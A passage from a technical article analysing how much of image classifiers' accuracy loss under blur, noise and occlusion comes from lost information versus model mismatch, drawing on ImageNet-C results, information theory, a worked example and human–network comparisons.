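| Contrast | 85.3% | 71% | 89% |
| Elastic transformation | 64.6% | 85% | 146% |
| Pixelation | 71.8% | 77% | 111% |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77% | 132% |

ResNet-50 lost much less accuracy than AlexNet under fog and changes in brightness, but more under frosted glass blur, elastic transformation and JPEG compression. The two models lost similar amounts under noise and most kinds of blur, so the claim of little change holds for these degradations, at least when the loss is measured in percentage points.

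Other networks in the paper did better than ResNet-50 on the degraded images. ResNeXt-101 has a clean error of 21.0%, only 2.9 points lower than ResNet-50's, but its mCE is 62.2% and its relative mCE is 80.1%. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean photographs (25.6%) but has a lower mCE (73.4%). All of them classified the same degraded images, so some of ResNet-50's loss was avoidable.

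Hendrycks and Dietterich also tried processing the images before classification. One method evens out the brightness levels in each region of the image. After ResNet-50 trained briefly on images processed this way, its mCE fell from 76.7% to 74.5%, while its clean error hardly changed. As with the restored faces, this small gain must come from reducing mismatch loss. A noise-removal program raised the mCE to 82.1%, probably because it also smoothed away fine detail in images that weren't noisy.

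### Limits of a single score

Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for how hard a degradation was for AlexNet, not for how much information the degradation removed. Some of AlexNet's errors are due to mismatch. If AlexNet were unusually bad at noise, other networks would get misleadingly good noise scores even on images that contained ample evidence of the object.

The adjustment may not suit other networks either. AlexNet's average errors were similar for Gaussian noise and shot noise, at 88.6% and 89.4%. But in *SwordBench* (2026), which tests methods for changing a network's internal representations, these two similar kinds of noise were not equally difficult for the network CLIP at the same severity. Gaussian noise visibly lowered CLIP's accuracy from severity 3, and shot noise only from severity 4.

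How degradations rank also depends partly on the settings that experimenters choose, and different settings can reverse the order. Dodge and Karam found low contrast to be one of the milder degradations for their networks, which included a version of AlexNet. In ImageNet-C, however, AlexNet's error averages 85.3% under contrast changes, higher than under any of the four blurs.

The relative score also gives small losses a large weight. AlexNet lost only 17 points under JPEG compression, so ResNet-50 has a relative error of 132% after losing just 5 to 6 points more. Under Gaussian noise, where AlexNet lost 45 points, ResNet-50 would have to lose over 14 points more than AlexNet to get the same score. A degradation that does little damage can therefore raise the average. SqueezeNet, a small network, has a relative error of 229% on JPEG compression, although most of its other scores are between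 100% and 118%.

Corruption error also averages over severities, so a network whose accuracy declines steadily can have the same error as one that fails suddenly at severity 5. Saxena and colleagues warn that mean accuracy can hide such failures in vision-language models too.

### Networks trained on web images

Scores on ImageNet-C have since improved a lot. *DINOv3* (2025) trained a large network on images without labels, then kept it fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top, using ordinary ImageNet photographs. It reached 88.4% accuracy on clean photographs and an ImageNet-C error of 19.6%, against about 61% for ResNet-50. This comparison assumes that 19.6% is a plain error rate. If it was calculated relative to AlexNet's errors, the plain error rate is even lower.

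One classifier correctly identified 80.4% of the degraded images, so an ideal classifier would do at least as well. Even if it made no mistakes on clean photographs, the ideal classifier would lose at most 19.6 points to degradation. ResNet-50 lost about 37, so at least 17 of those points were avoidable, provided that both tests used the same image files. The avoidable loss is probably larger, because no known classifier is perfect on clean ImageNet photographs.

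The strongest degradations also leave more evidence of the object than they appear to. *SwordBench* omits severity 5 because the damage often obscures the object. But DINOv3 averaged 80.4% accuracy across severities 1 to 5, compared with 88.4% on clean photographs. If it was no more accurate at severities 1 to 4 than on clean photographs, its accuracy at severity 5 must have averaged at least 48% (5 × 80.4 − 4 × 88.4), with 1,000 classes to choose from.

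High accuracy on clean photographs still doesn't guarantee a low error on ImageNet-C. In the same comparison, SigLIP 2, a network trained on pictures paired with text, scored 89.1% on clean photographs, slightly more than DINOv3, but its ImageNet-C error was 30.0%. PEcore, also trained on pictures and text, scored 89.3% on clean photographs and had an ImageNet-C error of 22.7%. Differences this large on the same images show that mismatch loss persists in modern networks.

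Blur and noise are common on the web, and *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that the damage in ImageNet-C is no longer unfamiliar to networks trained on such images. Training them this way in effect breaks the rule against training on the test degradations, though not deliberately, and they aren't fixed classifiers in the strict sense. Their high scores are weak evidence that a network can handle new kinds of damage, but still good evidence that the damaged images contain enough information to identify the objects.

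### Answers that change, and answers that don't

Accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, because gains on some images cancel losses on others. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured such changes with a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, which contains sequences of very slightly altered photographs. With very little Gaussian noise added, AlexNet's top answer differed from its answer to the clean photograph in 23.65% of cases, and ResNet-50's differed in about 14%. Noise this weak removes little information, but it can change a network's top answer when two answers were nearly tied.

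In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 13 vision-language models multiple-choice questions about images with 19 kinds of degradation at five severities. They tracked both the models' answers and the probability each model assigned to each option. The test needs these probabilities, which many commercial systems don't reveal.

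The 849 test questions come from a pool of 4,000 taken from six existing benchmarks and tried on three small models. Selection favoured questions that differed most in content from the rest and those on which the small models' answers changed with the severity of the degradation. The results therefore overstate how often degradation changes an answer in ordinary use.

The drop in average accuracy ranged from 4.0 points for Falcon2, which started at 44.1%, to 11.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL, which started at 66.7%. Qwen2.5-VL was the most accurate model on clean images and also lost the largest share of its clean accuracy. Falcon2 may have lost less partly because it started closer to chance level and had less accuracy to lose.

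To describe the probabilities, Sui and colleagues used two quantities. The first is the normalised entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the K options:

S = −Σ p(k) · log p(k) / log K

The first measure is 0 if one option has all the probability and 1 if all options are equally likely. The second is the gap between confidence and correctness. If the model gives its chosen answer probability m, the gap is 1 − m when the answer is right and m when it is wrong, so it is near 0 for a confident right answer and near 1 for a confident wrong one.

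They then sorted all pairs of clean and degraded images by whether the answer was right before and after:

| Clean → degraded | Share of cases | Change in entropy | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 39.91% | +0.029 | +0.019 |
| Right → wrong | 12.04% | +0.106 | +0.679 |
| Wrong → right | 4.82% | +0.012 | −0.516 |
| Wrong → wrong | 43.23% | +0.012 | −0.006 |

Accuracy fell by 7.2 points overall, but almost 17% of answers switched between right and wrong. Of all answers, 12% became wrong and 4.8% became right, so more than half of the switches cancelled out in the accuracy figure.

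When an answer stayed correct, the probability of the chosen option fell by an average of 0.019. Sui and colleagues call this silent degradation and warn that it is dangerous. The probability also fell in Dodge and Karam's example photographs, but the average drop here is small, and it includes both mild and severe degradations.

The cases that went from right to wrong are more worrying. Before degradation, the gap was 1 − p, where p is the model's confidence in the right answer. Afterwards it was q, the model's confidence in its wrong answer. The gap grew by 0.679 on average, and 1 − p can't be negative, so the models gave their wrong answers an average probability of at least 67.9%. A system that flagged only low-confidence answers would miss many of these errors. However, the probabilities come from the models' raw scores for the options, and Sui and colleagues caution against treating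 them as calibrated, so a model that gives answers a score of 68% may not be right 68% of the time.

As severity increased, more of the models' initially right answers became wrong, most of all under blur, while slightly more of their initially wrong answers became right. Sui and colleagues attribute the improvement to instability rather than better recognition. This is plausible, since an initially wrong answer can only stay wrong or become right, so random changes will correct some answers by chance.

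A smaller experiment found little effect from mild blur. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compared two models compact enough for small devices: SmolVLM2, with 500 million parameters, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with about 7.6 billion, stored in 4 bits each. On 100 images that both models had handled correctly, blurring with σ = 2 lowered each model's accuracy from 100% to 97%. The 95% confidence interval for each drop runs from 0 to 7 points, so the test can't show whether either model is more sensitive to blur.

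The blur was also weaker than its σ of 2 pixels suggests, because Erol used a window of 5 by 5 pixels. That window cuts off the bell curve only one σ from its centre, which reduces the spread to about 1.3 pixels. Images that two models have already answered correctly are also likely to be easy.

Erol repeated the test with the same Qwen model stored in 16 bits, which scored 97% both before and after blurring, and concluded that 4-bit storage makes the model more sensitive to blur. The evidence for this is weak, because the 4-bit version also scored 97% on the blurred images. The two versions differed only on the clean images, which were selected in a way that guaranteed the 4-bit version a score of 100%.

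Erol found that on 2,000 open questions about clean images, the 4-bit Qwen model's average confidence was 0.999, but only 55.6% of its answers were right. A score that is almost constant can't separate right answers from wrong ones, even before the images are degraded. Erol did not measure confidence on the blurred images.

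## What it means to remove information from an image

The comparisons between networks showed that some accuracy loss is avoidable. Calculating how much requires an exact definition of the information in an image. The amount of information removed is different from how much the pixels changed and from how bad the picture looks.

### Changed pixels, bad appearance and lost information

A photographic negative differs from the original at almost every pixel and looks strange, but it contains exactly the same information, because subtracting each value from 255 restores the original. Painting over the last digit of a car's number plate in the plate's background colour changes very few pixels and leaves the photograph looking natural, but it removes information needed to read the plate.

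Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, make a similar distinction for programs that restore damaged images. A restored image can be close to the original pixels, look natural or be useful for classification, and they argue that no program can do best at all three. They prove only that stricter limits on pixel error and appearance never lower the smallest classification error a program can reach. Whether the aims conflict depends on the case. In a toy example in *Task-Oriented Lossy Compression with Data, Perception, and Classification Constraints* (2024), leaving a noise-free image unchanged is best for all three aims, but adding noise makes them conflict.

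Blau and Michaeli had already shown, in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017), that low pixel error and natural appearance are at odds. A single hidden pixel is enough to see why. Suppose that it was either black (0) or white (1), with equal probability. Filling in mid-grey (0.5) gives a squared error of 0.25 every time, the lowest possible average, but the originals contain no grey pixels. Choosing black or white at random looks natural, but it is wrong half the time, so the average squared error is 0.5. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives the general formula for the smallest squared error of a perfectly natural-looking restoration:

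D = D* + (P*)²

D* is the smallest squared error possible when the restored images don't have to look real, and P* measures how far the guesses that achieve this error differ, as a collection, from real images. For the hidden pixel, D* = 0.25 and P* = 0.5, so the formula again gives 0.5. Neither way of filling in the pixel gives information about its original value, so a restored picture can look sharp and natural without being more informative.

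### Label information and best achievable accuracy

For classification, the relevant quantity is label information, the mutual information between image X and label Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), where H(Y) = −Σ p(k) · log₂ p(k)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the class before anyone looks at the image, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty afterwards. With 16 equally frequent classes, H(Y) is 4 bits. If every image narrows the choice to two equally likely classes, H(Y | X) is 1 bit, so the label information is 4 − 1 = 3 bits.

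Label information is a property of a whole collection of labelled images, and it depends on what the labels describe. The same photographs of dogs may contain plenty of information about the breed and none about the owner.

Best achievable accuracy is the accuracy of an ideal classifier, which always picks the most probable class given the image. Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, define the corresponding error rate, the Bayes error. In terms of accuracy,

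A* = average over images x of the largest p(k | x)

A loss of label information in bits doesn't convert directly into a loss of accuracy, because two image collections can have the same label information but different best achievable accuracies. With four equally frequent classes, for example, H(Y) is 2 bits. Suppose that every image in one collection rules out two classes and leaves the other two equally likely. In a second collection, half of the images identify the class with certainty and the other half contain no information about it. The label information is 1 bit in both, but the best achievable accuracy is 50% in the first collection and 62.5% in the second.

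### Why degradation cannot help an ideal classifier

Let Z be the degraded version of image X. The data processing inequality states that

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

provided that Z depends on the label only through X. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the matching result for accuracy with two classes: the best achievable accuracy on Z is never higher than on X. The reason holds for any number of classes and is the same as in the comparison of VGG-Face's results with the mouth covered and with the scarf: anyone who has the original image can degrade it and then apply the best classifier for degraded images.

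The proviso matters because if a program blurred only the dogs in a collection, the blur would reveal the label and accuracy could rise. Similarly, if people mostly photograph foxes at night, grain in a real photograph is evidence of a fox. Experiments that apply the same degradation to every class avoid this problem.

Theisen and colleagues prove that reversible changes do not affect the best achievable accuracy, whereas irreversible ones can lower it but don't always. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) gives a harmful example, the function |x|, which drops the minus sign from negative numbers. If one class has negative values and the other positive, the function makes the two classes overlap.

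Liu and colleagues show that, with two classes, an irreversible change leaves the best achievable accuracy unchanged as long as no degraded image could have come both from an original that favoured one class and from an original that favoured the other. Suppose that half of the dog-like pictures in a collection are 90% likely to show a dog and the other half 60%, and that an equal number of cat-like pictures have the same probabilities of showing a cat. If a degradation makes all the dog-like pictures identical, and likewise all the cat-like ones, the information about the label falls from 0.28 to 0.19 bits, but the best achievable accuracy stays at 75%.

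### What blur, noise and occlusion destroy

**Blur.** A Gaussian blur of width σ multiplies the contrast of a striped pattern by

exp(−2π²σ²f²)

where f is the frequency of the pattern in cycles per pixel. This factor is never zero, so in exact arithmetic one could undo the blur by dividing each pattern by its factor. Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin (2022), in *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation*, describe the same operation as heat spreading across the picture. They note that it is reversible in principle with infinite numerical precision, but not in practice.

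Stripes that repeat every four pixels have f = 0.25. If the light and dark stripes differ by 100 grey levels, a blur with σ = 2 multiplies that difference by 0.0072, leaving about 0.7 of a level. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so rounding erases the stripes if they vary around a brightness of exactly 128. Around 128.5, they can survive as an alternation between 128 and 129. At σ = 5, an ideal Gaussian blur leaves a difference of about four trillionths of a level. A 64-bit number can record a difference that small, but an 8-bit pixel cannot, so the stripes vanish.

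Reversing the blur also magnifies any error. At σ = 2, the program has to multiply the four-pixel stripes by about 139, so an error of half a level in that pattern becomes one of about 70 levels. *Coarse-Graining and Long-Range Response in Generated Systems* (2026) proves that this magnification grows without limit as patterns become finer. Pixels limit how fine a pattern can be, but the magnification is already severe for four-pixel stripes. How a team stores its blurred images therefore affects how much information they contain. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, rounded theirs to 8 bits before testing.

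Other blurs can destroy detail even in exact arithmetic. Averaging each run of four neighbouring pixels with equal weights completely removes stripes that repeat every four pixels, because every average covers one full cycle.

**Noise.** If the random values added to an image were known, they could be subtracted to recover the original, except where pixel values had been clipped. Without them, some uncertainty about the original always remains. Noise affects fine detail most because that detail is weak in the original image. As Rissanen and colleagues explain, the power in natural images falls roughly as 1/f², where f is spatial frequency, while the noise is equally strong at all frequencies. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise quadruples its power, which roughly halves the highest frequency at which the image is still stronger than the noise.

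Wood (2026), in *Operator-Based Information Theory for Imaging*, proposes measuring what an imaging system preserves by counting the patterns that stay above a noise threshold. He prefers this count to mutual information because it doesn't depend on assumptions about which images are likely. That independence is a drawback for classification, because the count is the same whether or not the patterns distinguish the classes. The count also excludes patterns too weak to reconstruct individually, although many of them together can still identify the class.

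Salt-and-pepper noise works more like scattered occlusion, and the extreme values mostly reveal which pixels it has replaced.

**Occlusion.** Covering a region destroys everything in it, but some of that information may also be present elsewhere in the picture. Write V for the visible part and C for the covered part. Then

I(V, C; Y) = I(V; Y) + I(C; Y | V)

The last term is the information that the covered part adds to the visible part, which is all that the occlusion removes. If a picture shows a bus's route number on both the front and the side, covering one of them removes no information about the route. But if a picture shows two dice and the label is whether they match, covering either die removes all the information about the label, even though the other die is still visible.

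### A worked example

In this example, each image has 100 pixels and belongs to one of two equally frequent classes, A and B. On a scale where zero is mid-grey, every pixel equals +0.2 in class A and −0.2 in class B, plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel is little help in telling the classes apart, because the noise is five times as large as the signal.

The classifier adds up the pixels and answers A if the total is positive. In class A the total averages 100 × 0.2 = 20, and the noise in it has a standard deviation of √100 = 10. The classifier is right unless the noise pulls the total more than two standard deviations below its average, so its accuracy is

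Φ(20/10) = Φ(2) = 97.7%

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Class B gives the same figure. No classifier can do better here, because the total contains everything the pixels reveal about the class.

Now replace 50 pixels, always the same ones, with −1. The remaining 50 have an average total of 10 in class A and −10 in class B, with a standard deviation of √50 ≈ 7.07. The best achievable accuracy is

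Φ(10/7.07) = Φ(1.41) = 92.1%

The fixed classifier does far worse. The replaced pixels add −50 to every total, so the totals average −40 in class A and −60 in class B. The totals are almost never positive, so the classifier labels almost every image B and its accuracy is about 50%.

Accuracy has fallen by 47.7 points. Information loss accounts for 5.6 of these (97.7 − 92.1) and mismatch loss for the other 42.1 (92.1 − 50). Moving the threshold from 0 to −50 would recover all of the mismatch loss.

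Other changes to the same images give very different results:

| Change | Best achievable accuracy | Fixed classifier | Information loss | Mismatch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 50 pixels set to 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 5.6 | 0 |
| 50 pixels set to −0.2 | 92.1% | 74.9% | 5.6 | 17.3 |
| 50 pixels set to −1 | 92.1% | 50.0% | 5.6 | 42.1 |
| Noise doubled in every pixel | 84.1% | 84.1% | 13.6 | 0 |
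| Every sign reversed | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0 | 95.4 |

The three occlusions remove the same information and differ only in what fills the covered area. Doubling the noise causes the largest information loss in the table but no mismatch, because the best rule is still to add up the pixels and compare the total with zero. Reversing every sign removes no information, since reversing the signs again restores the image. But it lowers accuracy to 2.3%, far below chance, because the classifier now misclassifies every image it used to classify correctly.

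Removing half of the pixels lowers an ideal classifier's accuracy by only 5.6 points because the pixels largely duplicate each other. The information the image carries about the label falls from about 0.91 bits to about 0.72, out of a possible 1.

### Estimating the split for real photographs

In the example, a formula gives the best achievable accuracy because the probabilities are known, but for real photographs they are unknown. Theisen and colleagues therefore train a generative model that turns Gaussian random numbers into pictures through reversible steps. These steps don't change the best achievable accuracy, so the researchers can calculate it for the Gaussian numbers and use the same value for the pictures. The value is exact for the model's pictures but only approximate for the real ones it imitates. The calculation takes so much memory that they used only pictures of 32 by 32 pixels.

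*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) discusses another approach, which uses soft labels. These give a probability for each class instead of a single answer. Averaging each image's largest probability estimates the best achievable accuracy. If people supply the probabilities, though, the estimate reflects what people can recognise, and a machine might use evidence that they miss.

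The simplest method is to train a matched classifier and measure its accuracy. The result is a lower limit on the best achievable accuracy, and it can be well below it if training data are scarce. Turgeman and Tirer analyse a classifier that averages the training images of each class and assigns a new image to the nearer average. With N training images per class, d noisy pixels and a class separation S, its accuracy is approximately

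Φ( √S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4S·N²)) )

S is the sum of the squared pixel signals divided by the noise variance. In the worked example with 50 pixels replaced, d = 50 and S = 50 × 0.04 = 2. A classifier trained on ten images per class reaches about 82% accuracy, and one trained on a hundred per class reaches about 91%, close to the limit of 92.1%. Estimating the information loss from the classifier trained on ten images per class would give about 16 percentage points instead of 5.6.

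Scarce data also explain why denoising images before training can help, even though it adds no information about the labels. Turgeman and Tirer used equally noisy CIFAR-10 images to train and test a network, with and without a denoiser trained on 15,000 separate clean images. Denoising lowered the error rate, most of all with an intermediate amount of training data. The benefit shrank as the training set grew further, which fits their theory that a classifier with unlimited data would gain nothing from denoising.

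### The claim under test

The claim that the loss simply reflects the information removed can now be put exactly. Let A(s) be the classifier's accuracy at severity s and A*(s) the best achievable accuracy. Then

information loss = A*(0) − A*(s)

mismatch loss = [A(0) − A(s)] − [A*(0) − A*(s)]

and the claim is that accuracy loss equals information loss, so that the mismatch loss is zero. The formula makes sense only for classifiers that do well on clean images. A program that always answers "bottle" loses nothing under any degradation, which would give it a negative mismatch loss.

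For a classifier that is close to ideal on clean images, the claim has three testable consequences:

- No other observer, human or machine, keeps more accuracy on the same degraded images.
- Retraining the classifier on degraded images does not help.
- Changes that remove equal amounts of information cost equal accuracy, and reversible changes cost nothing.

The first two follow because, if the claim is true, the classifier already has the best achievable accuracy, so no observer could do better and further training would not help. In the third, "equal amounts" has to mean equal drops in best achievable accuracy, because equal losses in bits can lower even an ideal classifier's accuracy by different amounts.

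All three fail in the worked example, which is designed to make the split visible and proves nothing about real networks. The next three sections cover the consequences for real networks in order.

It is easier to find evidence against the claim than for it. One observer who does clearly better is enough to show a mismatch loss, while failing to find one may only mean that all the observers tested share the same weakness. Retraining can also fail for reasons other than missing information, such as too few training images or an unsuitable network. Shuffling the pixels of every photograph by one fixed rule removes no information, but convolutional filters combine neighbouring pixels, so they find few useful patterns in the shuffled images even after retraining. It is hard to remove equal amounts of information in different ways because the best achievable accuracy is unknown. Reversible changes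 avoid this difficulty because they remove no information.

VGG-Face did better with the whole lower face covered than with only the mouth covered, which is evidence against the strict claim that accuracy loss tracks the information removed. The weaker claim that most of the loss is information loss could still be true.

### Information that a classifier can use

A defender of the claim could reply that label information is the wrong kind to measure, because it includes everything that any procedure could extract, and a real classifier can use only some of that. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory, the message contains as much information as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to a reader who can't break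 the code.

Their definition starts from a predictive family V, which is the set of models that the observer is allowed to use. Each model f takes an image x and gives every class y a probability f(x)(y). The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any model in the family can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(x)(y)

H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the models receive no image. Usable information is the difference:

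I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible model, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues also require V to include models that ignore the image and give constant probabilities, so usable information is never negative on average. It can be negative for a single image, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes as the case where the model would do better by ignoring its input. For example, if a model gives the correct class a probability of 50% without the image and 10% with it, the value for that image is log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.3 bits.

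Usable information doesn't obey the data processing inequality, since decrypting a message or turning a negative back into a normal photograph can increase it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that data can have high total information about a label but low usable information if its relationship to the label is too complicated for the family of models.

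The refined claim is that accuracy falls in step with the information usable by the classifier's family. This accounts for much that the original claim can't, including why a reversible change can be costly. The difficulty lies in choosing the family, as the worked example shows. Turn the fixed classifier's total T into a probability for class A with the formula 1/(1 + exp(−0.4T)), which is correct for the original images. The usable information, in bits, is then:

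| Family of models | Original images | 50 pixels set to −1 | Every sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fixed rule, or ignoring the image | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| Any rule of this form, with a free threshold and multiplier | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| All possible models | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

In the narrow family, usable information falls to zero after the occlusion. The total for a typical class A image is now −40, so the fixed rule gives the correct class a probability of about one in nine million, and a guess that ignores the image does better. This matches the fall in accuracy to 50%, but only because the family contains nothing except the classifier itself and constant guesses. The fall in usable information is therefore another description of the classifier's failure, and the refined claim risks becoming true by definition.

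Widening the family of models to let the threshold and multiplier vary removes the circularity. In this example, however, the usable information is then the same as for all possible models, and it no longer explains the fixed classifier's 50% accuracy after the occlusion or 2.3% after the reversal. Even with the narrow family, usable information doesn't match accuracy perfectly, because it is zero bits after either change.

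Xu and colleagues regard the need to state a family as "a feature instead of a bug", since it makes the assumptions explicit. This defence is fair if a researcher chooses the family before measuring the accuracy loss and for reasons independent of it. For example, one could propose that a network can use only fine texture. The refined claim would then make two falsifiable predictions, that blur lowers accuracy even after retraining and that cutting a photograph into large tiles and rearranging them lowers it only slightly.

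## Whether people still recognise the images that classifiers fail on

If a classifier loses accuracy only because degraded images contain less information, no other observer should do better on the same images. People are the obvious observers to try. Karahan and colleagues remarked that people easily recognise faces on which their networks failed, but they didn't test anyone. Tests with photographs of objects support an argument in four steps:

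1. People and a classifier try to label the same degraded images.
2. People label far more of them correctly.
3. The images must therefore contain enough label information for at least the accuracy that people reach.
4. So missing information can't explain the classifier's whole loss.

The third step holds because a person who names the object counts as a classifier, and no classifier can beat the ideal one. If people reach an accuracy of H(s) at severity s, then A*(s) is at least H(s), the information loss is at most 100% − H(s), and

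mismatch loss ≥ [A(0) − A(s)] − [100% − H(s)]

This bound is conservative because it accounts for an ideal classifier that makes no mistakes on the original photographs and does no better than people on the degraded ones.

### People and networks under noise

Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, compared people with networks in a laboratory. Participants saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds, then a mask, a pattern of random noise that cuts short the brain's processing of the picture, for another 200. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories. The short display and the mask were meant to limit the brain's use of feedback connections, which the networks lack because they pass signals only forwards, from the first layer to the last.

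Five people took the noise test, including one of the researchers. Each saw 160 photographs at each of eight noise levels, and never the same photograph twice. The networks classified random samples from the same pool. Adding uniform noise of width w = 0.1 had the following effect:

| Observer | No noise | w = 0.1 | Loss in points | Mismatch loss, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 5.4 | – |
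| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 45.9 | 21.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 47.7 | 22.8 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 50.7 | 25.8 |

People got 75.1% of the noisy pictures right, so at most 24.9 of the points that VGG-16 lost can be information loss. The other 21.0 must be mismatch loss. If the noise lowered an ideal classifier's accuracy only as much as it lowered people's, VGG-16's mismatch loss would be about 40 points. That figure is a guess, because people weren't ideal observers even without noise.

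VGG-16 and GoogLeNet both did better than people on the clean pictures, so people's advantage under noise doesn't come from being better at the task in general. With 800 human answers per noise level, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so the gap is also much too large to be sampling error. However, those answers came from only five people, which is a small sample if individuals differ a lot.

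Geirhos and colleagues also looked for the noise levels at which people and networks were about equally accurate:

| Accuracy | People | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 46% | w = 0.35 | w = 0.10 | w = 0.08 | w = 0.06 |
| About 17% | w = 0.60 | w = 0.19 | w = 0.15 | w = 0.10 |

People could cope with noise about three to six times as wide as the networks could. People and networks also made different mistakes, even when their accuracy was the same, and the difference grew with the noise.

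### One answer for almost every picture

At w = 0.35, people were still right 45.6% of the time, more than seven times chance. At the same level, AlexNet classified 92.3% of the pictures as bottles and GoogLeNet 85.7%, while VGG-16 classified 62.5% as dogs. This kind of preference, called response bias, limits accuracy. Only 6.25% of the pictures showed bottles, so even if the other 7.7% of AlexNet's labels had all been right, its accuracy could not have exceeded about 14%.

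Geirhos and colleagues measured the bias by the entropy of the answers, which is 4 bits if the answers are spread evenly over the 16 categories and 0 if they are all the same. AlexNet's answers had an entropy of at most 0.7 bits at w = 0.35. By w = 0.6, the entropy was close to 0 for both AlexNet and GoogLeNet. People kept using all the categories fairly evenly.

Lack of information alone wouldn't produce this pattern. An ideal classifier works out the probability of each class k from the picture x by Bayes' rule:

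p(k | x) = p(k) · p(x | k) / Σ p(j) · p(x | j)

Here p(k) is how common class k is, and p(x | k) is how probable the picture would be if it showed that class. If the picture contains no information about the class, p(x | k) is the same for every class and cancels out, leaving p(k). A classifier whose only problem was missing information would therefore predict the class frequencies in its training data.

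The networks didn't do this. VGG-16's bias towards "dog" might partly reflect class frequencies, because ImageNet contains over a hundred breeds of dog. But bottles are much rarer in ImageNet than dogs, so frequencies can't explain why AlexNet and GoogLeNet were biased towards "bottle". The bias also depended on the degradation. In the 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues, ResNet-152 was biased towards "bottle" under strong uniform noise but towards "dog" or "bird" under phase noise, which disturbs the alignment of the patterns that make up a picture. Class frequencies alone can't explain this change, because degrading the test images doesn't alter the training data.

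A better explanation is that the noise itself causes mismatch loss by raising the score of one class, much as the blacked-out pixels in the worked example pushed almost every total towards class B. Geirhos and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the networks treat noise as part of the object's texture, while people see it as a layer in front of the object.

Response bias doesn't lower accuracy once all label information is gone. At w = 0.35, however, people could still identify nearly half of the objects, so response bias there is evidence of mismatch loss. Forcing a network to vary its answers doesn't solve the problem. When Geirhos and colleagues flattened a network's probabilities and drew the answer at random from them, the answers were spread more evenly across classes, but accuracy fell dramatically because this method makes the decision more random without correcting the scores.

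### Twelve degradations

The 2018 study extended the comparison to twelve degradations and collected 82,880 human answers. Five or six people took each test, except the colour-removal test, which three people took. The networks were ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, all trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| People's lead over the networks | Degradations |
|---|---|
| Little or none | Removing colour, swapping colours |
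| Small | Low contrast, equalised power spectrum, phase noise |
| Larger | Uniform noise, blur, high-pass filtering, rotation, three kinds of eidolon |

Equalising the power spectrum gives all pictures the same balance of coarse and fine detail. High-pass filtering keeps only the fine detail. An eidolon is a picture distorted to resemble what people see at the edge of their field of view. In the 2017 experiments, people identified 75.3% of objects at one intermediate eidolon setting, while the three networks averaged 38.3%. Under the cautious bound, lost information can therefore explain at most 24.7 points of the networks' accuracy loss at that setting.

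People's small leads over networks are harder to interpret. Phase noise may remove so much information that no observer could do well, or people and networks may both be poor at using what remains, and we can't tell which by comparing them.

None of the twelve tests used occlusion. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) laid horizontal stripes over 80 ImageNet photographs. The stripes were always in the same places and were either black, a colour from the object or a colour from the surrounding scene. Participants saw a striped picture for 150 milliseconds, then an unstriped one, and decided whether both showed the same class of object. The 165 people in the final analysis were right 93.0% of the time without stripes, 87.4% with black stripes, 87.1% with object-coloured stripes and 85.5% with scene-coloured stripes.

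Chance in this test is 50%. If participants who couldn't tell guessed, the share who could tell was twice the accuracy minus 100%, and that share fell from 86% to between 71% and 75%. The vision models in the study chose among 1,000 classes, so their accuracies aren't comparable with these. The rankings of stripe colours by accuracy can still be compared. People did worst with scene-coloured stripes, while the older convolutional networks did worst with black ones.

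People, too, lose accuracy for reasons other than missing information. An ideal observer would do at least as well with scene-coloured stripes as with black ones, because it could recolour the stripes black. People did 1.9 points worse with the scene-coloured stripes, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.03 after correction for multiple comparisons). The cause is probably camouflage, because stripes that match the scene are harder to separate from it.

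### Experience and viewing time

Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam, who had shown in 2016 how badly blur and noise affect networks, asked whether missing information explains most of the drop in accuracy. For *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), they recruited 15 people online to identify ten breeds of dog. Participants first studied 250 clean example photographs and could look at them again during the test. They had no time limit and spent a median of six seconds on each clean validation picture. People scored 92.9% on those clean pictures, excluding one participant who scored 8%.

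The networks were about as accurate as people on clean pictures but much less accurate than people on blurred and noisy ones. They were still much less accurate than people after training on the same kinds of blur and noise, though that training used only 250 photographs. The noise went up to a standard deviation of 200 because people were still highly accurate at 100 in preliminary trials.

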